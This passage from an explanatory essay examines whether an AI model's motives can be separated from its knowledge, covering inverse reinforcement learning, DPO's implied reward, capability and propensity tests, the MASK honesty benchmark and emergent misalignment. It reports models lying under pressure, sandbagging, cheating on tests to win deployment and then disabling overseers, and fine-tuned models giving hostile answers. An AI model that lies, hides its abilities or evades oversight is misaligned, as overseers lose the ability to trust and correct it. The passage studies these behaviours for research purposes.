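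Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that the sensible split of a human policy is much more complex than the absurd ones. It would have to record, for instance, how far an irrelevant number changes what people will pay for something, and why the effect seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. This part of the argument is weaker, because the sensible split may be complex and still be the shortest way to generate such a complicated policy. The absurd splits would then be slightly longer, because they have to generate the policy first. Similarly, someone could describe the universe as starting empty and obeying a single law that lists everything that ever happens, yet few people conclude that simplicity is useless for finding physical laws.

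Even if this objection succeeds, the sensible split is only a few lines of code shorter than the alternatives, and a change of programming language could make it longer. People usually agree about one another's motives because they share further assumptions, such as that an agent tends to pursue what it wants. That assumption rules out the assistant that always picks what it hates, but it doesn't come from observing behaviour.

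### The reward implied by post-training

For post-trained models there is a more specific version of the problem. Developers often train a model to earn reward $r(x,y)$ for its answer $y$ to a prompt $x$, with a penalty for moving away from a reference model, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. The number $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. For each prompt, training aims to maximise

$$\sum_y \pi(y \mid x)\left[r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right]$$

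To find the best policy, define

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y)/\beta}\;\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}{Z(x)}$$

where $Z(x)$ is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1. Substituting this into the objective turns it into

$$\beta \log Z(x) - \beta \sum_y \pi(y \mid x)\log\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi^*(y \mid x)}$$

The first term doesn't depend on the policy. The sum in the second term is never negative, and it is zero only if $\pi = \pi^*$, so $\pi^*$ is the optimum. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, rearrange the formula to recover the reward from the policy:

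$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

The last term is the same for every answer to a given prompt, so it makes no difference to which answers the model favours.

The formula works whether or not anyone trained the model with a reward. Given any final model and any reference model that assign non-zero probability to the same answers, it returns a reward for which the final model is optimal. Networks normally give every token a non-zero probability, so almost any pair of models meets this condition.

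Rafailov and colleagues mention a misconception that half of all people believe. Developers would like a model to know about it without repeating it in half of its answers. Suppose that a final model gives the misconception, answer A, with probability 0.2 and the correct answer, B, with probability 0.8. With $\beta = 1$, the implied preference depends on the reference:

| Reference probabilities of A and B | Log ratio for A | Log ratio for B | Implied preference |
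|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 and 0.3 | −1.25 | 0.98 | B by 2.23 |
| 0.5 and 0.5 | −0.92 | 0.47 | B by 1.39 |
| 0.1 and 0.9 | 0.69 | −0.12 | A by 0.81 |

The final model is the same in every row. It has come to favour the truth compared with the first reference and the misconception compared with the last, although it still gives the correct answer four times out of five. What counts as its motive therefore depends on what we take as its starting knowledge.

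It isn't clear that the added term is a motive. In *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, Korbak and Perez (2022) interpret the same mathematics as belief updating, with the reference model as the prior and the reward as the evidence. If developers fine-tune a model on the name of a new prime minister, the formula will include a reward for saying that name, but most people would say that the model had learned a fact.

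### The model that came before

One reply is that the choice of reference isn't arbitrary, because each post-trained model was developed from a particular base model. This rules out invented references, but it can still leave several real ones. In the procedure that Rafailov and colleagues describe, for example, the reference is usually a model already given some training on good answers, rather than the base model.

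The first and last references in the table could be stages in one model's history. Suppose that the base model gives the misconception 70% of the time, that training on good answers reduces this to 10%, and that training on human ratings then raises it to 20%, perhaps because raters like familiar answers. The first round of training favours the correct answer by 3.04 and the second favours the misconception by 0.81, for a net preference of 2.23 for the correct answer. Both comparisons are accurate, and developers would learn from the second that the ratings are doing damage.

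These figures measure changes to the model, though, and a change can involve knowledge, motive or both. A base model also contains more than knowledge. It may repeat a misconception because people often do, and if the persona account is right, it can already simulate characters with many different motives. Subtracting its probabilities from the final model's would miss any motive that the Assistant inherited unchanged.

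### Many goals and many environments

Varied behaviour rules out many explanations that fit a single choice. Planning derives a policy from a goal and a model of the world, and inverse reinforcement learning derives a goal from a policy and a model of the world. In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) recover the third element, a model of the world, from a policy and a set of goals.

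Their method gives the agent a choice between two ways of succeeding. Suppose a robot can press a button that opens a door 30% of the time. Before pressing it ten times, the robot must predict whether the door will open "at most $r$" times or "more than $r$" times, and it succeeds if the prediction is correct. If $r$ is 2, "more than two" is the better choice, with a 62% chance of being correct. If $r$ is 3, "at most three" is better, with a 65% chance. A robot that understands the button will therefore switch to "at most" when $r$ reaches 3, which shows that its policy contains a figure of roughly 30%. With a hundred presses it would switch at 30, which gives a more precise estimate.

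Richens and colleagues prove that this works for imperfect agents too. If an agent achieves goals of up to $n$ steps with at least $1 - \delta$ times the best possible chance of success, the error in the recovered probability is at most

$$\sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

where $P$ is the true probability. For $P = 0.3$ and $\delta = 0.1$, the error is at most 0.22 for goals of 11 steps and 0.07 for goals of 101 steps. Richens and colleagues also tested a version of the method in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. The recovered model became more accurate as the agent learned to achieve longer goals, even though it failed completely at some of them.

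The robot's choices also rule out an explanation like the one about Alice flattering Bob, in which the robot secretly wants to fail and has mistaken beliefs about the button. To choose "more than zero", such a robot would have to think that zero openings in ten presses was more likely than not. To choose "at most three", it would have to think that three or fewer openings was less likely than not. These beliefs contradict each other, because zero openings also counts as three or fewer, so no consistent belief about the button would make a robot that wants to fail choose this way. A robot that wants to fail but always succeeds by mistake would still fit the choices, and ruling it out requires an assumption about how sensibly the robot acts.

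The proof has other limits. It assumes that the agent sees the whole state of its environment, although *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the result to cases where the agent sees only part of it. The policy of an agent that pursues only immediate outcomes gives no information about the probabilities, since such an agent can succeed by knowing which action is best without knowing how likely it is to work. Even when a policy does contain this information, Richens and colleagues don't claim that the agent uses it to plan or knows it in any deeper sense. The method also relies on the agent pursuing the goals it is given, so a model that deliberately did badly would appear to know less than it does.

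*A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) explains that even if an agent is rational and the observer knows how its world works, behaviour determines the reward only up to an adjustment that depends on the agent's state. For example, paying a traveller five coins for taking any road to an inn and charging five for leaving the inn doesn't change the traveller's total earnings from a round trip. The adjustment may matter if somebody reroutes a road, because one traveller might value taking the road and another reaching the inn. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a survey, describes a proof that observing an agent in sufficiently varied environments allows the inferred reward to carry over to new ones, even if those observations don't determine the reward completely.

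#### When the surroundings change

Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, show how much can remain open when an observer has data from only one environment. In their example, a medical AI chooses between two treatments, and it has learned exactly how each one affects patients' health and blood pressure. It then has to treat patients who also take a second drug that fixes their blood pressure. Two models of the underlying causes fit all the original data equally well, but they disagree about the average benefit for the new patients:

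| | Treatment 0 | Treatment 1 |
|---|---|---|
| First causal model | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Second causal model | 0.8 | 0.4 |

An AI that used the first model would choose treatment 1 for these patients, while an AI that used the second would choose treatment 0, even though both have the goal of helping the patients recover. The original data restrict the advantage that the AI could attribute to treatment 1 to between −0.4 and 0.8, whereas without the data it could be anything from −1 to 1. Data from further environments would narrow the range again.

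Bellot and colleagues then suppose that the AI pursues its own measure of health instead of the official one. If a patient who is healthy by the official measure has at least a 90% chance of being healthy by the AI's measure, the range widens to between −0.64 and 0.82. If nobody knows how the two measures are related, the range returns to −1 to 1, so behaviour in the original environment provides no guidance.

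Language models pose the same problem on a larger scale. *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) argues that if a model can recognise tests, a finite set of tests can only narrow it down to a group of models that behave alike on them. *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* describes three members of such a group. One cheats on coding tests because it wants reward, another because good scores will get it deployed and give it power, and a third because it has picked up a collection of narrow habits. They behave alike in training, but the second may try to disable its overseers after deployment, while the third is unlikely to pursue such an unfamiliar plan competently.

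These differences would show up in behaviour in situations that nobody has tested. A complete table of the models' probabilities would reveal them, so someone who believes only in the conditional distribution can accept them. The three absurd splits are different because even the complete table would not rule them out.

### Evidence from inside the agent

Armstrong and Mindermann write two programs for Alice. One estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls if it is above 50%. The other estimates it from Bob's behaviour and calls if it is below 50%. Both call in this hand, but anyone who reads the code can see which Alice wants money. But the reader has to trust that the variables mean what their names suggest, and a neural network's variables have no names. Researchers have to work out their meanings with probes and edits, as Okcu and colleagues did when they estimated a model's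 beliefs and preferences in a grid world.

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, doubt that either behaviour or internal evidence can provide an objective measure of goals. They argue that such measurements show only how well a system fits the framework an observer has chosen. Their main example is a mouse looking for cheese in a maze. The mouse may want this piece of cheese, any cheese, or just to stop being hungry. If there is no cheese in the maze, a mouse looking for some may be indistinguishable from one that is wandering about. If two mice are competing for the cheese and one walks away from it, that mouse may be bluffing or may have a poor sense of smell.

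An experimenter can answer some of these questions by putting cheese in the maze, swapping one piece for another or feeding the mouse beforehand. There will always be finer distinctions that nobody has tested, but the same is true of a person who wants a cup of coffee, and that gives us no reason to think the person might equally well want tea.

Their objections to internal evidence are more troublesome. Different networks may implement the same goal in different ways, so a probe that works on one may fail on another. A goal may also depend on things outside the agent. Suppose a mouse has learned to look for something yellow in a maze where only cheese is yellow. If it later runs to a yellow block, it may want yellow things, or it may want cheese and have mistaken the block for some. To separate its motive from its knowledge, we have to decide how to describe its goal, and there may be no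 fact inside the mouse that settles which description is right. An agent may not even have an internal representation of its goal. Rajcic and Søgaard cite research in which brain cells in mice tracked progress through a task rather than a particular goal.

Rajcic and Søgaard's own experiment is less persuasive. They trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two tasks that involved sorting points into groups, then trained classifiers to tell from a network's weights which task it had learned. The classifiers did no better than chance. But the networks had learned different tasks, so their weights presumably differed in some relevant way that the classifiers missed. Sorting points is also a poor example of having a goal, and weights alone don't show what a network does with a particular input. Rajcic and Søgaard are open to the view that measures of goals are useful in practice, provided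 that researchers state their assumptions and use the measures in suitable settings.

### Hidden or absent

Motive and knowledge could still be different things in a language model. The absurd splits fit Alice's policy as well as a chatbot's, even when her program openly contains an estimate of her chances and a rule for using it. If the existence of many splits meant that none was real, Alice would have no real preference between money and love. To conclude that no split is real, we must also assume that there is nothing to a system beyond its outputs. That assumption is doubtful for networks too, because two networks with identical outputs can respond differently to the same training.

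But a program may have no real split between motive and knowledge. A third program could play the same hand by looking up the cards in a long list and finding "call" beside them, without estimating who will win or favouring either result. A network might work like the first Alice on some tasks, like the list on others, and in most cases like something in between. Its outputs can make some of these possibilities unlikely, especially if it achieves many unfamiliar goals that no list could have covered. Working out which part of its success is due to its motives requires either assuming that it acts sensibly or examining how it computes its answers.

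## Measuring what a model can do and what it tends to do

Most tests of language models depend on an often unstated assumption about motive. For example, an arithmetic test shows what a model can do only if the model was trying to do arithmetic. *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?* (Harding and Sharadin, 2024) includes trying in its definition of a capability, which a model has if it would reliably succeed at the task when it tried.

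### Success when a model tries

Harding and Sharadin's running example is Kevin's ability to tell Ming vases from forgeries. Kevin may have the ability but fail because he is distracted or the room is dark. He may also succeed without it, because he has memorised the vases in the test or because the forgeries happen to be in worse condition. Harding and Sharadin think practitioners usually count a model as able to do something if it reliably succeeds under some set of conditions. That definition still counts Kevin as able when he fails in a dark room, but it also wrongly counts him as able if he has only memorised the vases.

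Language models can also succeed by coincidence. Suppose a user tells a model to answer 57 to every question, then asks for 23 + 34. The answer is correct, but the model was only following the instruction. Harding and Sharadin say that a model is "trying" to add if adding is the best explanation of its output. An evaluator can test this by changing the prompt. If the model is trying to add, its output should change when one of the numbers changes and stay the same when the question is reworded.

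| Prompt for 23 + 34 | Output after changing 23 to 24 | Output after replacing "+" with "plus" | Trying to add? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain question | Changes | Stays the same | Yes |
| With an instruction to output 57 | Stays the same | Stays the same | No |
| With an instruction to output a random number from 50 to 60 | Probably changes | Probably changes | No |

A model that consistently answers 56 can pass both checks, so a model can try and still fail.

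Harding and Sharadin identify the model with the function that scores possible next tokens. They treat almost everything else as a background condition, including the wording of the prompt, the system prompt, the way software splits text into tokens, the rule for picking a token, and any filter on the output. Evaluators may vary these conditions to find the best performance, and may use different ones for different models, since a prompt that suits one may hinder another. If a perfect filter blocked all hate speech, the network would still have the general ability to write it, although the filtered product would not.

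The requirement to try partly answers the earlier objection that a model can answer anything if its context contains the answer. A model that copies the answer would fail the test, because it would keep copying the same answer after the question changed. But a model given a long prompt that encodes a whole method would probably pass, because its output would depend on the numbers in the question.

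To measure a capability in this sense, an evaluator discards the outputs that were not attempts and calculates the success rate among the rest. If lucky successes don't count,

$$P(\text{succeeds}) = P(\text{tries}) \times P(\text{succeeds} \mid \text{tries})$$

Suppose a model tries to answer 40 of 100 questions and gets 36 right. It succeeds 36% of the time overall, but 90% of the time when it tries. Harding and Sharadin use these two rates to distinguish between prompting techniques. Showing a model some solved examples works partly by making it more likely to try the intended task, whereas having it reason in writing makes it more likely to succeed when it tries. They warn that a few attempts are weak evidence of ability. The 90% figure would also overstate the model's ability if it tried only the easy questions.

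#### Whether trying is a motive

This kind of trying requires much less than a motive. A pocket calculator would pass the test for addition, though it doesn't favour correct sums over incorrect ones. The test concerns what one output depends on, whereas a motive should also help predict what the model does in other situations. Harding and Sharadin deliberately leave open whether models are agents.

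Motive matters when a model might be hiding an ability. Suppose a model adds correctly and then reports one more than the total. Its output changes with the numbers but not with the wording, so under the two checks it counts as trying to add and always failing. An evaluator who thought of "add, then add one" would have a better explanation and would see that the model can add, but the procedure doesn't guarantee that anyone will think of it. Harding and Sharadin accept that behaviour can't settle which explanation is best, and that researchers may have to look inside the model.

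The definition also has trouble with a model that never tries. Suppose training made a model unwilling to write hate speech under any prompt. The model might still succeed if it tried, yet it seems wrong to say that it can. A possible repair is to say that a model can do something only if some action is practically available to it and would lead to success if tried. Harding and Sharadin suggest measuring availability by the probability the model assigns to texts that would count as taking that action. Ability would then depend partly on how likely the model is to take the action, although the definition was supposed to keep the two separate.

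### How much of its ability a model uses

Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, measure how far a model uses its abilities on a task. They first test the abilities separately, then calculate how well a model that fully used them would do. If $S$ is the model's average score on the task, $S_{\text{random}}$ is the average score from acting at random, and $S_{\text{able}}$ is the best average score possible with the model's abilities, then goal-directedness is

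$$\text{GD} = \frac{S - S_{\text{random}}}{S_{\text{able}} - S_{\text{random}}}$$

A model scores 1 if it does as well as its abilities allow and 0 if it does no better than chance. A score above 1 would mean the researchers had underestimated the model's abilities.

The tasks involve three to five simulated blocks, each between 5 and 10 cm high. Models can measure a block any number of times, but each measurement has a random error of about 10%, so careful models should measure several times and average the results.

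| Task | What the model has to do | Abilities tested separately |
|---|---|---|
| Information gathering | Build the tallest possible tower from two blocks | Estimating heights |
| Cognitive effort | Divide blocks of known height into two towers as equal as possible | Thinking of arrangements, evaluating them and choosing one |
| Plan and execute | Do the same and build the towers, despite random slips and distracting text | The same three, plus building a specified arrangement |
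| Combined | Do all this without knowing the heights | All of the above |

An invented example shows how the calculation works. Suppose the blocks are 6, 8 and 9 cm high. The three possible two-block towers are 14, 15 and 17 cm, so random choice gives an average of 15.33 cm. When measuring heights is its only task, the model is accurate enough to find the tallest tower 90% of the time and would otherwise build the 15 cm one, for an average of 16.8 cm. In the full task, it measures less carefully and finds the tallest tower only 60% of the time, for an average of 16.2 cm. Its goal-directedness is

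$$\frac{16.2 - 15.33}{16.8 - 15.33} \approx 0.59$$

Another model might also average 16.2 cm in the full task because it can't estimate heights any better, so its goal-directedness would be 1. The first model, however, could have done better by using the abilities it already had.

Everitt and colleagues tested eight models in March and April 2025: Google DeepMind's Gemini 1.5 Flash, 1.5 Pro and 2.0 Flash; OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o; and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku and 3.7 Sonnet. Most fell short of full goal-directedness, especially when they had to gather information. Every model measured each block fewer times when measuring was only part of a larger task. Gemini 1.5 Pro measured five blocks once each, wrote that it should probably take more measurements, and built a poor tower without taking any more.

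A model's goal-directedness sometimes didn't match its success. No model did the plan-and-execute task perfectly, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash did almost as well as their abilities, measured separately, allowed. The GPT-4 models were excellent at building a specified arrangement as a separate task but did no better than the others on the plan-and-execute task, so they scored lower on goal-directedness.

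Gemini 2.0 Flash built better towers when a system prompt told it to "really go for it" and worse ones when the prompt said that its answer didn't matter, most clearly with five blocks. Even with encouragement, the model performed far below its measured ability. The encouragement may have been too weak to change the model's inclination, or something other than inclination may have limited its performance.

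Researchers also infer a model's abilities from its behaviour in a particular context. If the model makes little effort even when measuring is its only task, it will look less able than it is, and therefore more goal-directed than it is. Everitt and colleagues assume that short tasks take less motivation than long ones. They found that longer contexts didn't explain the decline in careful measuring, but other explanations remain. Developers may have trained models to finish quickly, giving the models a competing goal. A model might also believe that rough estimates are good enough for building a tower, so the shortfall would partly reflect a mistaken belief.

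The models ranked in roughly the same order on all four tasks. Apart from the Gemini models, the order was also similar when Everitt and colleagues measured how persistently each model rebuilt a 15-block tower that kept falling down. This makes goal-directedness look more like a lasting property of a model than a reaction to one prompt. Everitt and colleagues leave it to larger studies to establish how well the measure predicts behaviour in other settings.

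### A threshold for capability and a band for propensity

Romero-Alvarado and colleagues tested prediction directly, using different mathematical curves for the two properties. For capability, they use a standard curve from educational testing. If a model has capability $\theta$ and a question has difficulty $b$, the chance of success is

$$P = \sigma(a(\theta - b)), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-x}}$$

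where $a$ sets how steeply the curve rises. The chance is 50% when capability equals difficulty and keeps rising as capability increases.

For propensity, $\theta$ has to fall within a band from $b_l$ to $b_u$. If $r$ is half the width of the band, then

$$P = \frac{\sigma(a'(\theta - b_l))\;\sigma(a'(b_u - \theta))}{\sigma(a'r)^2}, \qquad a' = a + e^{1/r} - 1$$

The first factor in the numerator falls when the propensity is too weak, and the second when it is too strong. Dividing by the denominator makes the chance of success exactly 1 in the middle of the band, and adjusting the steepness keeps it near 0.5 at the edges.

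One of their examples offers a choice between a certain \$10, a 50% chance of \$30 and a 1% chance of \$500. The second option has the highest average payoff, \$15. A very cautious agent would take the \$10, and a reckless one would take the chance of \$500. They place the band for this question between −3 and 1 on a scale of risk aversion. With $a = 1$, an agent at −1 is certain to succeed, one at either edge has about a 0.54 chance of success, and one at 3, two units above the band, has about a 0.04 chance. By contrast, an agent whose capability is two units above a question's difficulty has about a 0.88 chance of success.

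The width of the band reflects how much harm a bias does. If a red pot holds \$100 and a blue one holds \$101, even a slight preference for red leads to the wrong choice, but a mild preference does no harm if the blue pot holds \$200.

As the upper limit of the band goes to infinity, the propensity curve becomes the capability curve. The difference between the curves therefore depends on the task as well as the property. On a task where extra caution never hurts, caution would have the same curve as a capability. A steadily rising curve does not by itself show that a property is knowledge or skill rather than an inclination.

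#### Setting propensities with prompts

Romero-Alvarado and colleagues measured four propensities in twelve models: preferring red to blue, avoiding risk, introversion, and answering questions beyond one's knowledge. For each, they wrote about 250 easy questions, so that mistakes would mostly reflect bias. They then used seven system prompts, ranging from a strong push one way to a strong push the other way.

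In 37 of the 48 combinations of model and propensity, the measured propensity had a correlation of at least 0.9 with the level set by the prompt. Introversion was the main exception. Its correlation reached 0.9 in only four models and was 0.12 in one. Models also differed without a system prompt. For example, Llama 3.2 scored −2.79 for risk aversion, close to the reckless end of the scale.

#### What propensities add to a forecast

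To see whether propensities improve predictions, the researchers trained a second program to forecast which questions a model would get right. They gave it 18 ratings of the capabilities each question required, then added ratings of the propensities that would help or hinder success. They scored the forecasts by AUROC, the chance that a question the model got right has a higher forecast than one it got wrong. Gekhman and colleagues' measure of knowledge similarly counts correctly ranked pairs. Random guessing has an AUROC of 0.5, and a perfect ranking has an AUROC of 1.

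The first test used 360 questions, half of which had no answer in the accompanying text, so a tendency to answer regardless should matter. Adding ratings for that one propensity raised the average AUROC by between 0.016 and 0.019, depending on how the system prompt had set the models' tendency to answer. When the prompt didn't push the models either way, the average rose from 0.673 to 0.689. Adding the other three propensities made little further difference on average in two of the three settings, and lost most of the gain in the third. This suggests that the gain came from the relevant propensity, because if any extra description of a question improved the forecast, the other three should have improved it too.

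The second test used six existing benchmarks not designed to measure propensities, including law school and civil service exams. When the forecasting program had trained on questions from the same benchmarks, including propensities raised AUROC by 0.0015, which could easily be chance (p = 0.38). When it forecast results on a benchmark it had not seen, including propensities raised AUROC by 0.019 (p = 0.0068) and improved the forecasts for ten of the twelve models. The p-value is the probability of a result at least this uneven if propensities made no systematic difference.

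An increase of 0.019 means the forecast correctly ranks about 19 more pairs in every 1,000. This is modest support for separability in prediction, where a second variable should be most useful. With familiar benchmarks, the program may already have learned which combinations of required capabilities go with failure, including failures that a propensity caused. The p-value is also better evidence about models than about tasks, because the twelve models answered the same questions from only six benchmarks, and the gain might be different on another six.

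The ratings describe what a question requires, such as caution, and the program learns how a particular model responds to that requirement. A model that often fails when caution is needed may prefer taking risks or may misjudge the odds. The forecast can be right in either case, so the improvement shows that propensities are useful for prediction, but not that they are motives.

### Having true beliefs and stating them

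Many tests of whether models tell the truth mix knowledge with honesty, because a model can say something false while honestly reporting what it believes. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) measures the two separately. It measures accuracy by comparing a model's belief with the facts, and honesty by comparing what the model says under pressure with that belief.

| | States its belief | Contradicts its belief |
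|---|---|---|
| Belief is true | Accurate and honest | Accurate but lying |
| Belief is false | Inaccurate but honest | Inaccurate and lying, even if the statement happens to be true |

Each of the 1,500 examples includes a prompt that gives the model a reason to state a falsehood, such as a role in which the truth would be inconvenient. The researchers also asked the model the same question neutrally three times, and for yes-or-no claims they added two related questions. If the answers agreed, the researchers counted them as the model's belief, and otherwise they recorded that the model had no belief. Another language model extracted the claims from the answers, and the final results matched human labels in 86.4% of 150 sampled cases.

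The researchers tested 30 models. Among those they list, the rate of lying ranged from 26.6% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 63.0% for Grok 2. The most capable models generally had true beliefs in over 70% of cases, but none of the leading models was openly honest in more than 46%, and many evaded the question instead. These rates don't show how often models lie in ordinary use, because people wrote the prompts to make them lie.

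Across 27 models, those trained with more computation tended to be more accurate (a rank correlation of 0.873) but less honest (−0.599). A rank correlation is 1 if two orderings match exactly and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. A single score for "truthfulness" would have hidden these opposite trends.

The fall in honesty is less certain than the rise in accuracy, because the honesty score is the share of all cases in which a model doesn't lie, including those where it has no stable belief. Two models that each lie in 40% of the cases where they have a stable belief can therefore get different scores just because one has stable beliefs more often. If the first has them in half of all cases, it lies in 20% of all cases and scores 80% for honesty. If the second has them in 90%, it lies in 36% and scores 64%. Larger models did give more consistent answers, so this could explain some of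 the negative correlation between scale and honesty. In a post about *The MASK Benchmark*, the researchers say that other versions of the score gave weaker negative correlations, and that they are confident only that honesty doesn't improve with scale.

Someone who believes only in the conditional distribution could describe a lie as one claim having different probabilities in two contexts. To check whether a lie involved more than that, Ren and colleagues followed up GPT-4o's statements by asking whether it had lied, in a question designed to remove the pressure. Its answers agreed with their labels in 83.6% of cases. This makes simple confusion about the facts less likely, but the follow-up question is also a context, and models may have learned to recognise the kind of statement that people call a lie.

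A further experiment comes closer to measuring motive. The researchers had models choose between outcomes such as returning a lost wallet and falsifying a financial report, and calculated how strongly each model favoured honest outcomes. Models that favoured them more lied less, with a correlation of −0.519 when the calculation included cases without a stable belief. These preferences helped predict lying on other subjects, as a motive should. But the experiment compared different models, and thorough safety training could produce both a stronger preference for honest outcomes and fewer lies without one causing the other.

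#### Later results

Honesty scores have risen a lot since these tests. On the 500 unpublished examples in Scale Labs' *MASK*, GPT-4o scores about 60%, Claude Sonnet 4 with reasoning about 95%, and the highest-scoring model about 96%. Reasoning before answering raised Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score from about 72% to 82%. Between 25% and 35% of responses are evasive or come from models without a stable belief, so a high score doesn't mean a model always openly states the truth.

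The improvement has not been steady. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a set of notes on Anthropic's tests, gives scores of 95.4% for Claude Mythos Preview, 90.3% for Claude Opus 4.6 and 89.1% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 reports that the model outperforms Mythos 5 on most tests of ability but is less honest under pressure than recent Claude models. It more often follows system prompts that ask it to state things it knows are false when it judges the harm to be low.

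Mythos 5.1 declines to answer factual questions less often than Mythos 5. It gives more correct answers and more incorrect ones, which leaves its overall score slightly lower, within the margin of error. Either increase could come from a greater readiness to guess, so neither count alone shows whether Mythos 5.1 knows more or less than Mythos 5.

### Stated values and actual choices

Asking models what they value is a simple way to measure their motives, but their answers often differ from their choices in realistic situations. In *Mind the Gap*, Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026) show that the size of this difference depends on how researchers ask. They had 24 models compare 16 values, such as privacy and truthfulness, in pairs, and ranked each model's stated values from its answers. They then ranked the values again from the model's choices in 3,000 moral dilemmas that put the same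 values in conflict, and calculated the correlation between the two rankings.

When models had to pick one value in every abstract comparison and one action in every dilemma, the correlation between their preferences in the two settings varied widely between models. It rose for many of them when they could also answer the abstract comparisons with "equal preference" or "depends". For Llama 3.1 405B, it rose from about 0.2 to about 0.7. Models gave these neutral answers in 48% to 100% of the comparisons, so forced choices had made many weak or absent preferences look definite. Excluding the neutral answers left a ranking based on stronger preferences, which better matched the models' forced choices in the dilemmas.

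When Mahajan and colleagues allowed neutral responses in the dilemmas too, the correlation fell to around zero or below for many models. Some models hardly ever made a definite choice, which left few choices to build a ranking from. The low correlation may therefore come from too little data rather than from a conflict between words and actions. Some models may also have no overall order of values, and their preferences may depend on the details of each dilemma.

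The gap between stated and revealed preferences thus depends partly on how researchers measure it. This matters for any claim that a model knows the right values but doesn't act on them. A researcher who used forced choices throughout might conclude that Llama 3.1 405B barely acts on its stated values, but would find that it mostly does if the model could express indifference at the first stage.

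Mahajan and colleagues also put each model's own ranking of values into its system prompt before giving it the dilemmas. This often made the model's choices match its ranking less closely, and consistently so for Claude models. They cite earlier research in which a similar method improved agreement by about 23% with three values but only about 4% with six. A list of 16 values may be too long to guide a choice, or may interfere with preferences the model already has.

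The contrast with Romero-Alvarado and colleagues' results bears on what counts as a propensity. A system prompt that tells a model to avoid risk is part of the context, so a risk score measured under that prompt describes the network and the prompt together. The same network can have a different score under each of seven prompts, and all seven are facts about its conditional distribution. The longer prompts failed, which suggests that the network also contributes something that instructions don't easily override. Measurements without a steering prompt are better evidence of that contribution, especially when they predict choices on tasks of a different kind.

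## Whether training can change one without the other

A system prompt can push a model towards caution or risk without changing its weights. Training changes the weights, so it allows a more direct test of whether an intervention can change motive and knowledge separately. A full test needs to find one kind of training that changes what a model favours but not what it knows, and another that does the reverse.

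### The logic of double dissociation

Neurologists call such a pair of results a double dissociation. Suppose a stroke leaves one patient able to understand speech but hardly able to speak. Speaking and understanding may depend on different parts of the brain, or speaking may be harder, so that any damage to a single language system shows up there first. A second patient who speaks fluently but understands very little would make the single system less plausible, because damage to it shouldn't affect speaking first in one person and understanding first in another.

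Fine-tuning can also damage a model generally. If a model gives more hostile answers after training but does as well as before on a science test, its motives may have changed, or hostility may be a more sensitive sign of general damage than the science score. To rule out the second explanation, researchers need another kind of training that changes the science score but not the hostility.

Suppose a single quantity $z$ determined both the science score, $f(z)$, and the rate of hostile answers, $g(z)$. Training could then change one alone only by moving $z$ across a range where the other stays constant. This can easily happen. A test so easy that every version of the model gets full marks will show no change in knowledge, and a model that already gave no hostile answers can't give fewer. A good experiment uses tests on which both measures can rise or fall.

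### Insecure code and broad ill will

The best-known candidate for a change of motive alone is emergent misalignment, which Betley and colleagues discovered in early 2025. They fine-tuned GPT-4o, a model from 2024, on about 6,000 requests for Python code in which the assistant's answers contained security flaws. Nobody had asked for the flaws, and the assistant didn't mention them. As Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, recount, the resulting model praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations that had nothing to do with code. The experiment had two controls:

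| Training set | User's request | Assistant's code | Broad misalignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insecure | Ordinary coding task | Insecure | Yes |
| Secure | The same task | Secure | None found |
| Educational | Insecure code for a legitimate purpose, such as a class | Insecure | None found |

The misaligned model gave bad answers 20% of the time on eight questions that the researchers had picked because the answers were interesting. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) points out that the rate was 6% on 48 questions the researchers had fixed in advance. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports that the effects were strongest in GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct.

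The secure control shows that training on code doesn't by itself make a model hostile. The educational control is more informative because the model practises writing the same flawed code, but the exchange suggests something different about the assistant.

The persona account predicts this result. Suppose, for illustration, that a malicious assistant would add an unrequested flaw to its code 40% of the time and a helpful one 2% of the time. A single flawed answer then raises the probability that the assistant is malicious from 1% to about 17%. If the user asks for the flaw, both kinds of assistant would probably supply it, so the answer is little evidence of malice. The view that the network has its own goals can also explain the result, because it may be that only the unrequested flaws taught the network to favour harm. Someone who thinks the model is only a conditional distribution can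 describe either outcome, but to predict which one occurs they would need a further assumption about how training generalizes.

#### Measuring ability as well

Betley and colleagues' misaligned models scored lower than the original model on TruthfulQA, a test built around popular misconceptions, with 47.4%. The lower score doesn't show whether knowledge or motive changed, since a model that repeats a misconception may have lost the fact or become more willing to say false things. Ren and colleagues drew this distinction between accuracy and honesty.

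Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, measured ability before and after training with tests of science, arithmetic and instruction-following. They fine-tuned eight open models on each of 13 datasets known to cause misalignment, then looked for eight kinds of bad behaviour, leaving out questions on the subject of the training. If a behaviour's rate was $r$ before training and $r'$ afterwards, they reported the increase as a share of the room left for it:

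$$\Delta = \frac{r' - r}{1 - r}$$

An increase from 0.5 to 0.7, for example, gives a $\Delta$ of 0.4. These are the averages for five of the models:

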